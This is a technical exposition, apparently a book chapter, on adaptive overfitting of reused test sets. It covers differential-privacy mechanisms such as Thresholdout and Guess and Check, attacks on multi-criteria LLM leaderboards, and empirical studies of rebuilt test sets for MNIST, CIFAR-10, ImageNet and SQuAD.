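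*Frontier capacity* is the length of the longest sequence of models in which each one beats all its predecessors by at least a margin γ under some permitted weighting. The weighting can be different for each model. With one fixed weighting and a margin of 20 percentage points, the longest sequence has six models, which score 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

Free choice of weights allows far longer sequences. Suppose there are ten criteria, and each model scores 100% on a different set of five and 0% on the other five. If a user weights one model's five strong criteria equally and ignores the rest, that model gets 100%. Every other model scores 0% on at least one of those five, so it gets at most 80%. There are 252 ways to choose five criteria out of ten, so 252 models can be best in turn by a margin of 20 points. Allouah and Duchi proved that the number of models that can be best in turn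 grows exponentially with the number of criteria, even at a fixed margin.

### From log k to √k examples

Allouah and Duchi asked how large a test set the best possible mechanism needs for k submissions, given a small fixed error and a small fixed probability of failure. The required size changes sharply with the number of criteria. For any fixed number of criteria, it grows with log k, as it does for an ordinary leaderboard. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, it grows with √k, which is also the rate for scoring every adaptive submission accurately. Raising k from 1,000 to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

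The proof turns a leaderboard that reports only the best score into one that reports every score. It uses a long sequence of models, each of which is best under its own weighting. To learn another model's score, a developer adds a small multiple of that score to the scores of the next model in the sequence and asks for the matching weighting. The multiple is too small to overcome the margin γ, so the new submission is always the best under that weighting and the leaderboard reports its score. The developer then subtracts the known part and rescales the remainder to recover the other model's score.

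If the leaderboard is accurate to within ε, this procedure gives the unknown score to within 4ε/γ. The developer can repeat it as many times as the frontier capacity allows, choosing each new model based on earlier answers. The known lower bound for scoring every adaptive submission therefore applies to the weighted leaderboard too. Users' weightings don't need to be adaptive, because the developer can fix the whole sequence before the interaction starts.

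Restricting the choice of weights reduces the problem. If users can look at only one criterion at a time, each criterion can have at most about 1/γ clear improvements, so frontier capacity grows in proportion to the number of criteria. The √k requirement then applies only when the number of criteria is on the order of k, rather than log k.

Allouah and Duchi also designed the Frontier Ladder, a mechanism that nearly matches these limits. It keeps a list of the scores of models that were clear improvements. When a submission arrives, the mechanism checks whether it would beat everything on the list by a margin under at least one permitted weighting, not just the one the current user requested. Suppose the list contains a model with 100% on the first criterion and 0% on the second, and the next model has the opposite scores. A user interested only in the first criterion has no use for the new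 model, but the mechanism must keep its scores for later users who care about the second.

Like the Shaky Ladder, the Frontier Ladder adds noise to these comparisons and to the scores it keeps. Frontier capacity limits how many models can enter the list, and so how much information the mechanism releases. When there are so many criteria that this limit doesn't help, ignoring the list and publishing the best score for each requested weighting, with a little noise added, works better.

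### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four leaderboards to see whether having several criteria makes real benchmarks easier to exploit. HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite apply a standard evaluation method to five and ten tasks, respectively. LiveBench has six categories of regularly replaced questions. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard compared models with downloadable weights, in this case on six tasks.

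For each benchmark, they used a small set of questions to choose two models with complementary strengths, such as xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 for HELM Capabilities. They divided the remaining questions into a reused test set and a held-out set. The attacker submitted thousands of prompt routers that chose between the two models at random on each question, then submitted a majority vote of the routers that had scored well. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks.

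They compared two kinds of restricted feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard published a router's overall score only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the leaderboard published a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one.

They ran 250 trials, dividing the questions differently each time. In each trial, they measured the largest difference between the published best score and the best score on the held-out set. The table shows the 90th percentile of this difference and how often the final router was a false winner, meaning it beat or tied every original model on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

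| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

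The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial.

The amount of feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Capabilities, the Pareto rule released the scores of about 1,000 routers in an average trial, while the scalar rule released about two. On HELM Lite, the Pareto rule released about 13,000 and the scalar rule almost none. An attacker with scalar feedback therefore had hardly any scores to combine. The false winners that still appeared under scalar feedback probably come more from selection bias, since the best of 32,768 random routers can lead by luck.

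Some of the measured gap would exist even without an attack, because the reused sets were small, from 204 questions for LiveBench to 2,721 for HELM Lite. With 204 questions, even a single model fixed in advance has a Hoeffding margin of 9.5 points, and the held-out scores also have random error. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is more informative than the size of either gap, because both attacks used the same routers and questions.

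Requiring a clear improvement, as the Ladder does, reduced false winners on both leaderboards, but more on the scalar one. When a HELM Capabilities submission had to beat all earlier ones by more than half a point under some weighting, the rate of false winners under Pareto feedback fell from 93% to 67%. On the scalar leaderboard, a half-point requirement on the overall score reduced the rate from 56% to 8%. Larger margins lowered both rates further but eventually made the published best scores less accurate, because the leaderboard also withheld real improvements.

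In these deliberate attacks, someone submitted thousands of random combinations without trying to build a better model. Allouah and Duchi say their results leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which of a benchmark's many comparisons influenced later models and check whether the resulting gains persisted on new questions.

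## Noisy answers, differential privacy and the second use of Azuma

The Ladder protects a test set by withholding most scores. An organizer who wants to answer every submission can instead add random noise to each score, so that no answer depends much on any single test question. This method comes from research on privacy. Its analysis for a reused test set applies the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality to the noise rather than to the test questions.

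### Hiding each test question

*Differential privacy* is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006. On a leaderboard, each test question takes the place of a person. Let S and S′ be two test sets that differ in a single question. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, every developer and every set E of possible transcripts,

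P(transcript in E, given S) ≤ e^ε · P(transcript in E, given S′) + δ

The probabilities come from the mechanism's own noise. Here ε measures privacy, not a margin of error, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The term δ allows for a small chance of failure, and the simplest mechanisms have δ = 0. Exact scores are not private for any ε, because some swaps of a single question are certain to change the score.

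Privacy keeps the drift small. If δ = 0, swapping one question for another makes any transcript at most e^ε times as likely. By Bayes' rule, no kind of question can then be more than e^ε times as probable in the test set, given the transcript, as it is in the population. A model's expected test score is therefore at most e^ε times its population score, so

drift ≤ (e^ε − 1) · population score

If ε is 0.02 for the whole transcript, a model with a population score of 80% has a drift of at most 1.6 points. The bound holds for any model the developer builds from the transcript, because processing the answers further cannot make them less private.

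The simplest way to make a score private is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise with density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b). This noise has average size b and standard deviation √2·b. Replacing one of n questions changes a score by at most 1/n, so setting b = 1/(nε) makes one answer ε-private. For 10,000 questions and ε = 0.01, b is one percentage point.

The competitor in the earlier example learned the correct answer to question 17 by switching their submitted answer and watching the score change by 0.01 points. With this noise, any published score is at most about 1% more likely if one answer to question 17 is correct than if the other is. A competitor who starts out undecided can be at most 50.25% sure after seeing one score.

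### Adding up the privacy loss

A developer learns more from 1,000 such scores than from one. The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss is to add up the privacy parameters, which gives 10. That bound is useless, since e^10 is about 22,000. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved that the total loss usually grows only with the square root of the number of answers. They extended earlier arguments by Dinur, Dwork and Nissim from specific mechanisms to all differentially private ones.

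Their proof follows the *privacy loss*, the logarithm of how much more likely the published answers are with test set S than with S′. The probability of a whole transcript is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, L_1 + … + L_k, where

L_i = ln [ P(answer i, given S and the earlier answers) / P(answer i, given S′ and the earlier answers) ]

Smith (2025) points out in *Lecture 10* that both probabilities in each term are conditional on the same earlier answers. They therefore concern the same submission, however the developer chose it.

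Each loss lies between −ε and ε, and positive and negative losses nearly cancel. Suppose a model's score is 80.00% on S and 79.99% on S′, and the organizer holds S. Half the time the noise is positive, so the published score is above 80.00% and the loss is +0.01. Almost half the time the published score is below 79.99% and the loss is −0.01. The average loss is about 0.00005.

A short calculation gives a limit on the average loss for any ε-private answer. Let P and Q be the probabilities of an answer under S and S′. The average loss is the sum of P·ln(P/Q) over all answers. The corresponding sum with P and Q exchanged is never negative, so adding it can only increase the total:

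average loss ≤ Σ (P − Q)·ln(P/Q) ≤ ε·Σ |P − Q| ≤ ε(e^ε − 1)

The last step holds because P and Q differ by at most e^ε − 1 times the smaller of the two, and the smaller values add up to at most 1.

Subtracting its conditional mean from each loss leaves a martingale difference in an interval of length 2ε. By Azuma-Hoeffding, the sum of these differences exceeds r with probability at most exp(−r²/(2kε²)). If we set this probability to δ′ and add back the means, the total loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ′, no more than

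ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

All k answers together are then differentially private with this total as ε and δ′ as δ. For 1,000 answers at 0.01 each and a failure probability of one in a million, the first term is 1.66 and the second is 0.10. The total is about 1.76, while adding the 1,000 values directly would give 10.

The martingale argument failed for scores because the transcript contains information about the test questions. Here S and S′ are both fixed, and the only randomness comes from the noise and any random choices by the developer. The organizer draws new noise for every answer, so earlier answers don't help predict it. The conditional means are small but not zero, and *Replicable Composition* (2026) states Azuma's inequality in the form needed for such terms.

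Smith gives another proof without martingales. For two fixed test sets, one toss of a biased coin can simulate any ε-private answer. With ε = 0.01, the coin identifies the correct test set 50.25% of the time. A transcript of 1,000 adaptive answers therefore reveals no more than 1,000 independent tosses, which gives a slightly better total of 1.71.

The organizer doesn't have to fix the noise level in advance either. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) bounds the privacy-loss martingale simultaneously at all times, as a confidence sequence does for an average. The organizer can therefore choose the noise for each answer based on earlier answers, keep a running total of the privacy loss, and stop at any point.

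### From private answers to accurate scores

A total of 1.76 may be acceptable for protecting personal data, but it is far too large for a leaderboard. The factor e^1.76 − 1 is 4.8, so the limit on the drift is far above 100 points. Lowering that limit to about 2 points requires a total of about 0.02. For 1,000 answers on 10,000 questions, the Laplace noise would then have an average size of 83 points.

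An organizer therefore has to balance two errors, because more noise reduces the drift but makes the published scores less accurate. A *transfer theorem* combines the two: if a mechanism is private and its answers are close to the actual test scores, those answers are also close to the population scores.

Jung and colleagues prove this with a thought experiment. After the last answer, they replace the test set with a new one drawn from the posterior, the distribution of possible test sets given the transcript. The new test set is just as likely as the old one to have produced that transcript, so the published answers must usually be close to the scores on the new test set too. The answers were fixed before the replacement, so they can be close to the scores on most possible replacements only if they are close to the average score over the posterior, which is the model's expected test score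 given the transcript. Privacy limits the drift, which is the difference between this expected score and the population score.

Suppose that all the answers are within α of the test scores with probability at least 1 − β, and that the whole interaction is (ε, δ)-private. For any positive c and d, every published answer is then within

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population score, with probability at least 1 − β/c − δ/d. The organizer can make c and d small by choosing even smaller values of β and δ, which costs little because the required noise grows only with the square root of their logarithms.

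*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily and colleagues, 2015) gives an earlier proof that uses an imaginary monitor. The monitor is given the population scores and the results of the same kind of interaction on many separate test sets, and it picks the model with the largest error. Because it only processes private answers, its choice is also private, so the expected gap of the model it picks must be small. If large errors were common, the monitor would almost always find one, which would contradict that small expected gap.

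This proof gives the best possible rate but poor constants. In the version quoted in *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), a permitted error of 10 points requires a total ε of 0.0016. Jung and colleagues' theorem allows more than 0.04.

### How many questions this takes

For k answers and a total privacy parameter ε, the noise must be roughly √k/(nε), while the drift can be about ε. Their sum is smallest when they are about equal. Keeping the total error below τ therefore requires n to grow in proportion to √k/τ², up to logarithmic factors. If each question used fresh data, n would have to grow in proportion to k.

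Jung and colleagues give an explicit bound for normally distributed noise. The table compares the number of questions needed to keep every score within 2.3 points of the population score, with 95% confidence.

| Arrangement | 1,000 submissions | 1 million submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance, exact scores | 10,000 | 16,500 |
| Adaptive, reused set, noisy scores | 5.3 million | 200 million |
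| Adaptive, fresh questions each time | 10 million | 16.5 billion |
| Adaptive, reused set, exact scores | 15.6 million | 22.5 billion |

Adding noise to the scores greatly reduces the data needed for a million submissions, but cuts it only by about half for 1,000. For fewer than about 300 submissions, using fresh questions takes less data than adding noise. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues likewise found in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) that the worst-case bounds beat splitting the data only when the test set and the number of queries are both large. They called this a major obstacle to practical adoption.

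With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the best guarantee from the bound of Jung and colleagues is an error of at most 53 points. The noise alone would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The margin is 68 points for exact scores and 73 for splitting the questions, so all three guarantees are useless at this size.

### Thresholdout

An organizer can save most of this noise by answering in detail only when a model has overfitted its training data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a mechanism called Thresholdout that does this. The developer has full access to a training set, while the mechanism keeps a second set, the holdout, hidden. The organizer chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The mechanism then works as follows:

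1. Add Laplace noise with b = 2σ to T, to get a noisy threshold.
2. Receive a model and compute its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Add new Laplace noise with b = 4σ to the threshold, for this comparison only.
4. If the two accuracies differ by no more than the result, publish the training accuracy.
5. Otherwise, publish the holdout accuracy plus Laplace noise with b = σ, reduce the budget by one and draw a new noisy threshold as in step 1.
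6. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

When the training accuracy is about right, the developer learns only that it is, since they could already calculate it. Only the answers in step 5 use up the budget. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and, for large budgets, roughly with √B. The proof works for any first estimate, including one that doesn't come from training data, so a leaderboard could ask developers to predict their own scores.

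Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on simulated data with no pattern to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label, and split them equally between a training set and a holdout. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. From these, the analyst chose the features with the strongest correlations in the training set and combined them into one classifier.

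With an ordinary holdout and 500 features, this classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst selected features using Thresholdout's answers instead, the final classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout. In a second experiment, 20 of the features were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

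These runs used a threshold of 4 points and normally distributed noise of about one point. The theorem requires Laplace noise and far more data. For an error of at most 10 points over 1,000 queries, it requires about 1.7 million holdout examples with a budget of one and 100 times as many with a budget of 100. The experiment shows that Thresholdout can stop one common way of overfitting with 10,000 examples, but the theorem gives no guarantee at that size.

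### Measuring how much the answers reveal

Mutual information gives simpler bounds when we only need to bound the average gap. Daniel Russo and James Zou developed this approach in 2016, and Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky extended it in 2017. It leads to the bound √(I/(2n)), where I is the information the transcript contains about the test set. Li and Long used this bound for prompt examples.

If scores have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, each answer adds at most 1/(2nσ²) to I. When σ is 3 points and the test set has 10,000 questions, I is at most 56 (in natural logarithms) after 1,000 answers, so the expected gap is at most 5.3 points. The weighted majority-vote attack produces a gap of 12 points when scores are exact and about 2.1 points with this noise.

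The bound is therefore about 2.5 times the error a known attack achieves. Rogers and colleagues found a similar ratio for the typical error on 5,000 examples, even after 50,000 queries. Better proofs can't improve this bound much, so a smaller error would require a different mechanism or a developer who tries less hard to overfit.

However, the average gap can be small even if a few developers overfit severely. Suppose a mechanism publishes the whole answer key with probability 1% and otherwise reveals nothing. For 10,000 two-choice questions with random answers, this reveals an average of 69 units of information, not much more than the noisy scores do. The average gap is half a percentage point, but one developer in 100 gets a perfect score.

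Dwork and colleagues therefore introduced *max-information*, a worst-case measure. If a transcript's max-information is at most b bits, any error that would have probability p for a model fixed in advance has probability at most 2^b·p for a model chosen adaptively. Differential privacy limits max-information. Having few possible transcripts, as with the Ladder, also limits it, apart from a small failure probability. The limits add up over successive answers, so an organizer can combine both kinds of mechanism.

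Blanc's result on random subsets also bounds mutual information. If each query draws w questions from the test set and returns one of r possible answers, the information revealed is at most 4/n times the sum of w(r − 1) over all queries, according to the summary *Adaptive data analysis via subsampling*.

Suppose the organizer scores each submission on 100 separate random draws of one question, so every draw is a query with w = 1 and r = 2. After 1,000 submissions on a pool of 10,000 questions, the information is at most 40 units and the expected gap is at most 4.5 points. But a guesser's score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the scores are about as imprecise as scores with added noise. According to the summary, Blanc's method also supports far fewer submissions than the Ladder, so it is a poor fit for an ordinary leaderboard.

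### Limits for every mechanism

Hardt and Ullman, and then Steinke and Ullman, proved a limit of about n² adaptive queries, so no efficient mechanism can do much better than √k. Their proofs use fingerprinting codes, which can trace a pirated copy back to the customers who leaked it. An attacker who knows the population chooses queries so that every accurate answer reveals a little about which examples are in the test set. Encryption prevents the mechanism from seeing how a query treats examples outside the test set, so it can't use them to calculate the population answer. Eventually the attacker learns enough to choose a query whose average on the test set is very different from its population average.

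The proofs assume that secure encryption exists. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains that without a limit on computing time, a mechanism can answer almost exponentially many queries. But its running time grows in proportion to the number of possible examples, which is already about 10^30 with 100 yes-or-no features. The n² limit on queries also concerns an attacker who knows the population, which ordinary developers do not. For a test set of 10,000 questions, n² is 100 million, so the weak guarantees for 1,000 submissions come mostly from the accuracy required and the constants in the proofs.

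All these results assume that the test examples are independent. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) studies correlated data and allows only queries whose averages would be reliable without adaptation. It proves that mechanisms that only add noise can then answer only about n queries, instead of n². In the proof, the data set consists of a few distinct examples that each appear many times, so each answer reveals more about the data. Real benchmarks can have a milder form of this problem, for example when many questions refer to the same passage.

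### Guess and Check

The worst-case bounds guard against a skilled attacker, so they require wider error margins or more test data for every developer. Rogers and colleagues designed a framework called Guess and Check, in which these requirements grow mainly with the overfitting that actually occurs. It divides the test set into two parts. Any method, even one without a proof, can use the first part to guess a model's score and a margin of error. The framework then checks the guess against the second part and publishes it if it passes. If the guess fails, the framework publishes a rounded score from the second part and makes later checks stricter.

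The proof counts possible transcripts, as the Ladder's proof does. A long run of successful checks has only one possible transcript, so it adds little to the margin. If the organizer divides 10,000 questions equally between the two parts and every guess passes, Hoeffding's inequality gives the second part a margin of about 4.3 points at the 1,000th submission. The organizer could then guarantee a score to within 6 points whenever the guess and the check agree to within 1.7. After ten failed guesses, with corrections rounded to one point, the margin would be about 11 points.

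Normally distributed noise guaranteed only 53 points for the same number of questions and submissions. Guess and Check is also valid against any developer, but an attacker who causes many failures soon makes its margins too wide to be useful. In experiments by Rogers and colleagues, it improved on the worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude and beat splitting the data even with modest sample sizes. How well it would work on a leaderboard depends on how often real developers overfit the first part of the test set.

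## What competitions, rebuilt test sets and deliberate test-set tuning have shown

To measure how much real developers overfit, researchers need an estimate of each model's population score that doesn't come from the reused test set. They can get one from a *reserved sample*, which consists of examples that the organizer drew along with the test set but never used to give developers feedback. If no such sample exists, they can make a *rebuilt test set* by repeating the steps that produced the original.

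If the organizer randomly splits examples from one source into a reused test set and a reserved sample, a model's score on the reserved sample is an unbiased estimate of its population score. The reused score minus the reserved score therefore estimates the gap between the reused score and the population score, with some random error. This difference can't separate adaptive overfitting from selection bias, which also inflates the best reused score.

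A rebuilt test set has the same limitation and adds distribution shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts. In terms of accuracy,

old score − new score = gap + shift + sampling error

The shift is the model's population score on the old source minus its population score on the new one. The sampling error is small if the new test set has thousands of examples, but a single model's scores are not enough to separate the gap from the shift.

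### Kaggle's private test sets

Kaggle competitors see only their public scores until the contest ends, so the private test set is a reserved sample. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 that used accuracy, the only scoring rule for which they could calculate margins of error.

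In 33 of the 34 competitions, when every submission's private accuracy was plotted against its public accuracy, the fitted line was close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. If competitors had been overfitting, public scores would have kept rising while private scores leveled off.

The most popular of these competitions, "Can we predict voting outcomes?", received 35,247 submissions, and its public and private sets each had about 249,000 examples. For that many adaptive submissions, the bound based on the tree of possible transcripts has a margin of 94 percentage points, so it gave no useful guarantee. A majority-vote attack using the same number of submissions would produce a gap of about 12 points between public and private accuracy on two-choice questions. In the competition, the line fitted to the public and private scores stayed close to the diagonal, where the two scores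 are equal, even among the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores.

The public and private scores of the top submissions diverged in two of the four largest competitions. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, public accuracy was about one percentage point higher than private accuracy. Selection bias could explain this difference, since the union bound for 24,532 models fixed in advance gives a margin of 1.1 percentage points on that public set. In the TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge, private scores were higher than public scores.

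Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether luck alone could explain the differences. For each submission, they calculated how often a new random split of the test set would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. In the four largest competitions, large differences were mostly more common than luck would predict. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as we would expect if competitors were adapting to the public set. However, the test counts differences in both directions, and it assumes that every submission gets its own random split, when in fact similar models all gain or lose from the same split. With test sets this large, it also detects differences too small to matter.

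### The five competitions with large gaps

In most competitions, the average difference between public and private accuracy across all submissions was within two points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger positive differences. In one, about robots detecting surfaces, the organizers confirmed that the public and private sets were not independent samples from the same source. Another had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A third had a public set of 90 examples, and the last two had private sets of 209 and 100.

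Roelofs and colleagues did not count these five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the difference shrank among the very best submissions. That is reasonable for the robot competition, where the split was faulty, but less convincing for the competition with 90 public examples, because theory predicts the most overfitting on small test sets. Luck could also have produced a large difference there, since Hoeffding's margin for a single fixed model on 90 examples is 14 points, and we can't tell from the scores whether the cause was luck or overfitting. Based on all the accuracy competitions, Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

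### The lost MNIST digits

The creators of MNIST prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were later lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the original collection of handwriting. By then, researchers had been reporting results on the 10,000 published digits for about 25 years, but nobody had tested a model on the lost ones.

A network of a 1990s design classified 99.18% of the published digits correctly and 98.92% of the lost ones. The 0.26-point difference is slightly more than sampling error would normally produce. Other methods also did a little worse on the lost digits, including nearest neighbors, which labels a digit by its most similar training examples and leaves developers little to tune. The published digits may therefore be slightly easier. They weren't a fully random selection, since nearly half came from only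 48 writers.

For two of the methods, the settings that worked best on the published digits also worked best on the lost digits. For a third, the best network size changed from 700 units to 1,100, but the performance difference was not statistically significant. Yadav and Bottou concluded that the absolute scores had become slightly unreliable, while choices between models remained broadly sound.

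### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

No reserved sample exists for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 pictures from the same larger collection as the originals. They matched the original mix of search keywords so that, for example, stealth bombers made up the right share of the airplanes. One researcher did the labeling job that students had done for the original set, and another checked the labels. A year later, the team rebuilt the ImageNet test set with 10,000 pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals.

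Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models kept almost the same order, and the better ones generally lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. This pattern is evidence against the severe overfitting that the drops alone would suggest.

To separate overfitting from distribution shift, Recht and colleagues measured the slope of models' accuracy on the new test set against their accuracy on the old one. Suppose an older model scores 90% on the old test set and a newer one scores 94%. If the improvement is real and the new pictures are equally difficult, the newer model should also lead by about 4 points on the new set, for a slope of 1. If half of the improvement came from fitting the old pictures, it would lead by only 2 points, for a slope of 0.5. Newer models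 build on more rounds of testing, so growing overfitting should lower the slope. The measured slopes were 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

Harder pictures can also produce a slope above 1, which weakens it as evidence against overfitting. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. If every picture becomes harder by the same amount, weak classifiers lose more points than strong ones. An increase in difficulty that takes the older CIFAR-10 method from 85.6% to 73.1% would take the best model from 98.4% to 95.5%, which is exactly what it scored. If the best model had also overfitted more than the older method, it should have scored below 95.5%.

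The same calculation fits ImageNet less closely. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% on the original test set to 44.0% on the rebuilt one. The same increase in difficulty would take the best model from 82.9% to 73.7%, but it scored 72.2%. The 1.5-point gap could come from sampling error, a different spread of image difficulties, or a little more overfitting among the newer models.

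### A drop that is the same for every model

Overfitting that affects all models equally wouldn't change the slope. If every model had a gap of 5 points, the line would move down. Recht and colleagues acknowledged this and said that ruling out such overfitting would probably take a new sample from exactly the same source.

In their 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10 pictures that had never served as the benchmark's test set. They divided the 50,000 training pictures into five parts, retrained three models on four of the parts plus the original test set, and tested them on the remaining part. This kept the amount of training data the same. The models did at least as well on the remaining part as on the official test set. One scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, compared with 93.0% on the official set, and the best scored between 97.2% and 97.4%, compared with 97.1%.

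If fitting these models to the official test pictures had added several points to their scores, the scores should have fallen. The training pictures are not a perfect held-out sample, since developers had trained on them for years and may have tuned on some of them. But the result makes it unlikely that adaptive overfitting caused most of the 8-point drop in typical models' scores on the rebuilt set.

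### How much of the ImageNet drop was real

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that most of the ImageNet drop came from how Recht and colleagues chose the new pictures. To match the originals, they had asked online workers whether each picture showed the object in its label, then selected new pictures that workers accepted about as often as the old ones.

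The acceptance rates were noisy because each picture had answers from only about ten workers. Most candidate pictures from Flickr were less clear than those in ImageNet. So among pictures that eight out of ten workers accepted, the Flickr candidates were more likely than the ImageNet pictures to be mediocre ones with a lucky result. This is the same kind of selection bias, but in choosing pictures instead of models.

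When Engstrom and colleagues collected answers from 40 workers per picture, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. The slope became 1.01 ± 0.09, so it was no longer clear that better models lost less accuracy than weaker ones.

The correction removes one argument against overfitting but leaves the main one, which is that the line still doesn't flatten. It also limits how large a uniform gap could be. If the whole remaining drop were adaptive overfitting, the average gap on ImageNet would be about 3.6 points, unless the new pictures were easier in some other respect. Engstrom and colleagues thought that further differences in how workers judged the pictures might explain part of that drop.

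### Questions about Wikipedia

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues rebuilt the test set of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which tests reading comprehension. A model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question by selecting words from the passage. Its F1 score measures how closely those words match the answers people gave. Miller and colleagues collected 7,938 new questions using the original procedure, then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard exactly as their developers had submitted them.

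Scores fell by only 1.5 points on average. But the slope of new scores against old ones was 0.92, so higher-scoring models tended to lose more, as overfitting would predict. The best model, XLNet, fell by 2.7 points from 95.1, while an older model fell by 0.7 from 77.2.

The human results suggest a different cause. Several of the researchers answered about 1,000 of the new questions and about 1,000 from SQuAD's public development set. Their score also fell by 2.7 points from 95.1, even though they can't have overfitted the old test set by tuning against its scores. The new questions probably have slightly less consistent reference answers, which would matter most to those who get nearly everything else right.

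The SQuAD developers released the development set with its answers, and researchers used it heavily to choose between models. Models' scores on it still closely matched their scores on the hidden test set. The exceptions were three models whose developers had trained them directly on the development set, which is contamination rather than adaptive overfitting.

Changing the source of the text had a much larger effect than reusing the test set. Scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while the human score fell by 3 points or less. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, concluded from these studies that benchmark scores are typically reliable for new examples from the same source but often not for those from other sources. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* also takes the rebuilt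 image tests as evidence that adaptive overfitting was not the main cause of the drops on those tests.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

All of these studies examined what developers had already done. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, instead ran a controlled experiment. Hyperparameters are settings that control training, such as how quickly a model changes in response to its mistakes. Developers are supposed to choose them with a separate validation set, but many use the test set. The experiment measured how much this raises the score. Each run had four steps:

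1. Divide the data at random into a training set and equally large validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters.
3. Train a model with each combination and score it on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compare their test scores.

The validation and test sets are interchangeable, so the two chosen models have the same population score on average. The first model was chosen without using the test set, so its test score is unbiased. The average difference in step 4 therefore estimates the gap that tuning on the test set creates.

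They ran this 30 times for each of eight model designs on five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in all. MNIST-1D is a simplified version of MNIST. The last three benchmarks in the table are language tasks in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), or whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gain, by model design | Runs with no gain |
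|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48.3% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41.2% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 20.0% |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 12.9% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 25.8% |

When there was no gain, the reason was nearly always that the same model scored best on both the validation and test sets. The gains on CIFAR-10 also disappeared on the 2,000 pictures that Recht and colleagues had collected, where the models tuned on the test set scored 86.12% and those tuned on the validation set scored 86.16%.

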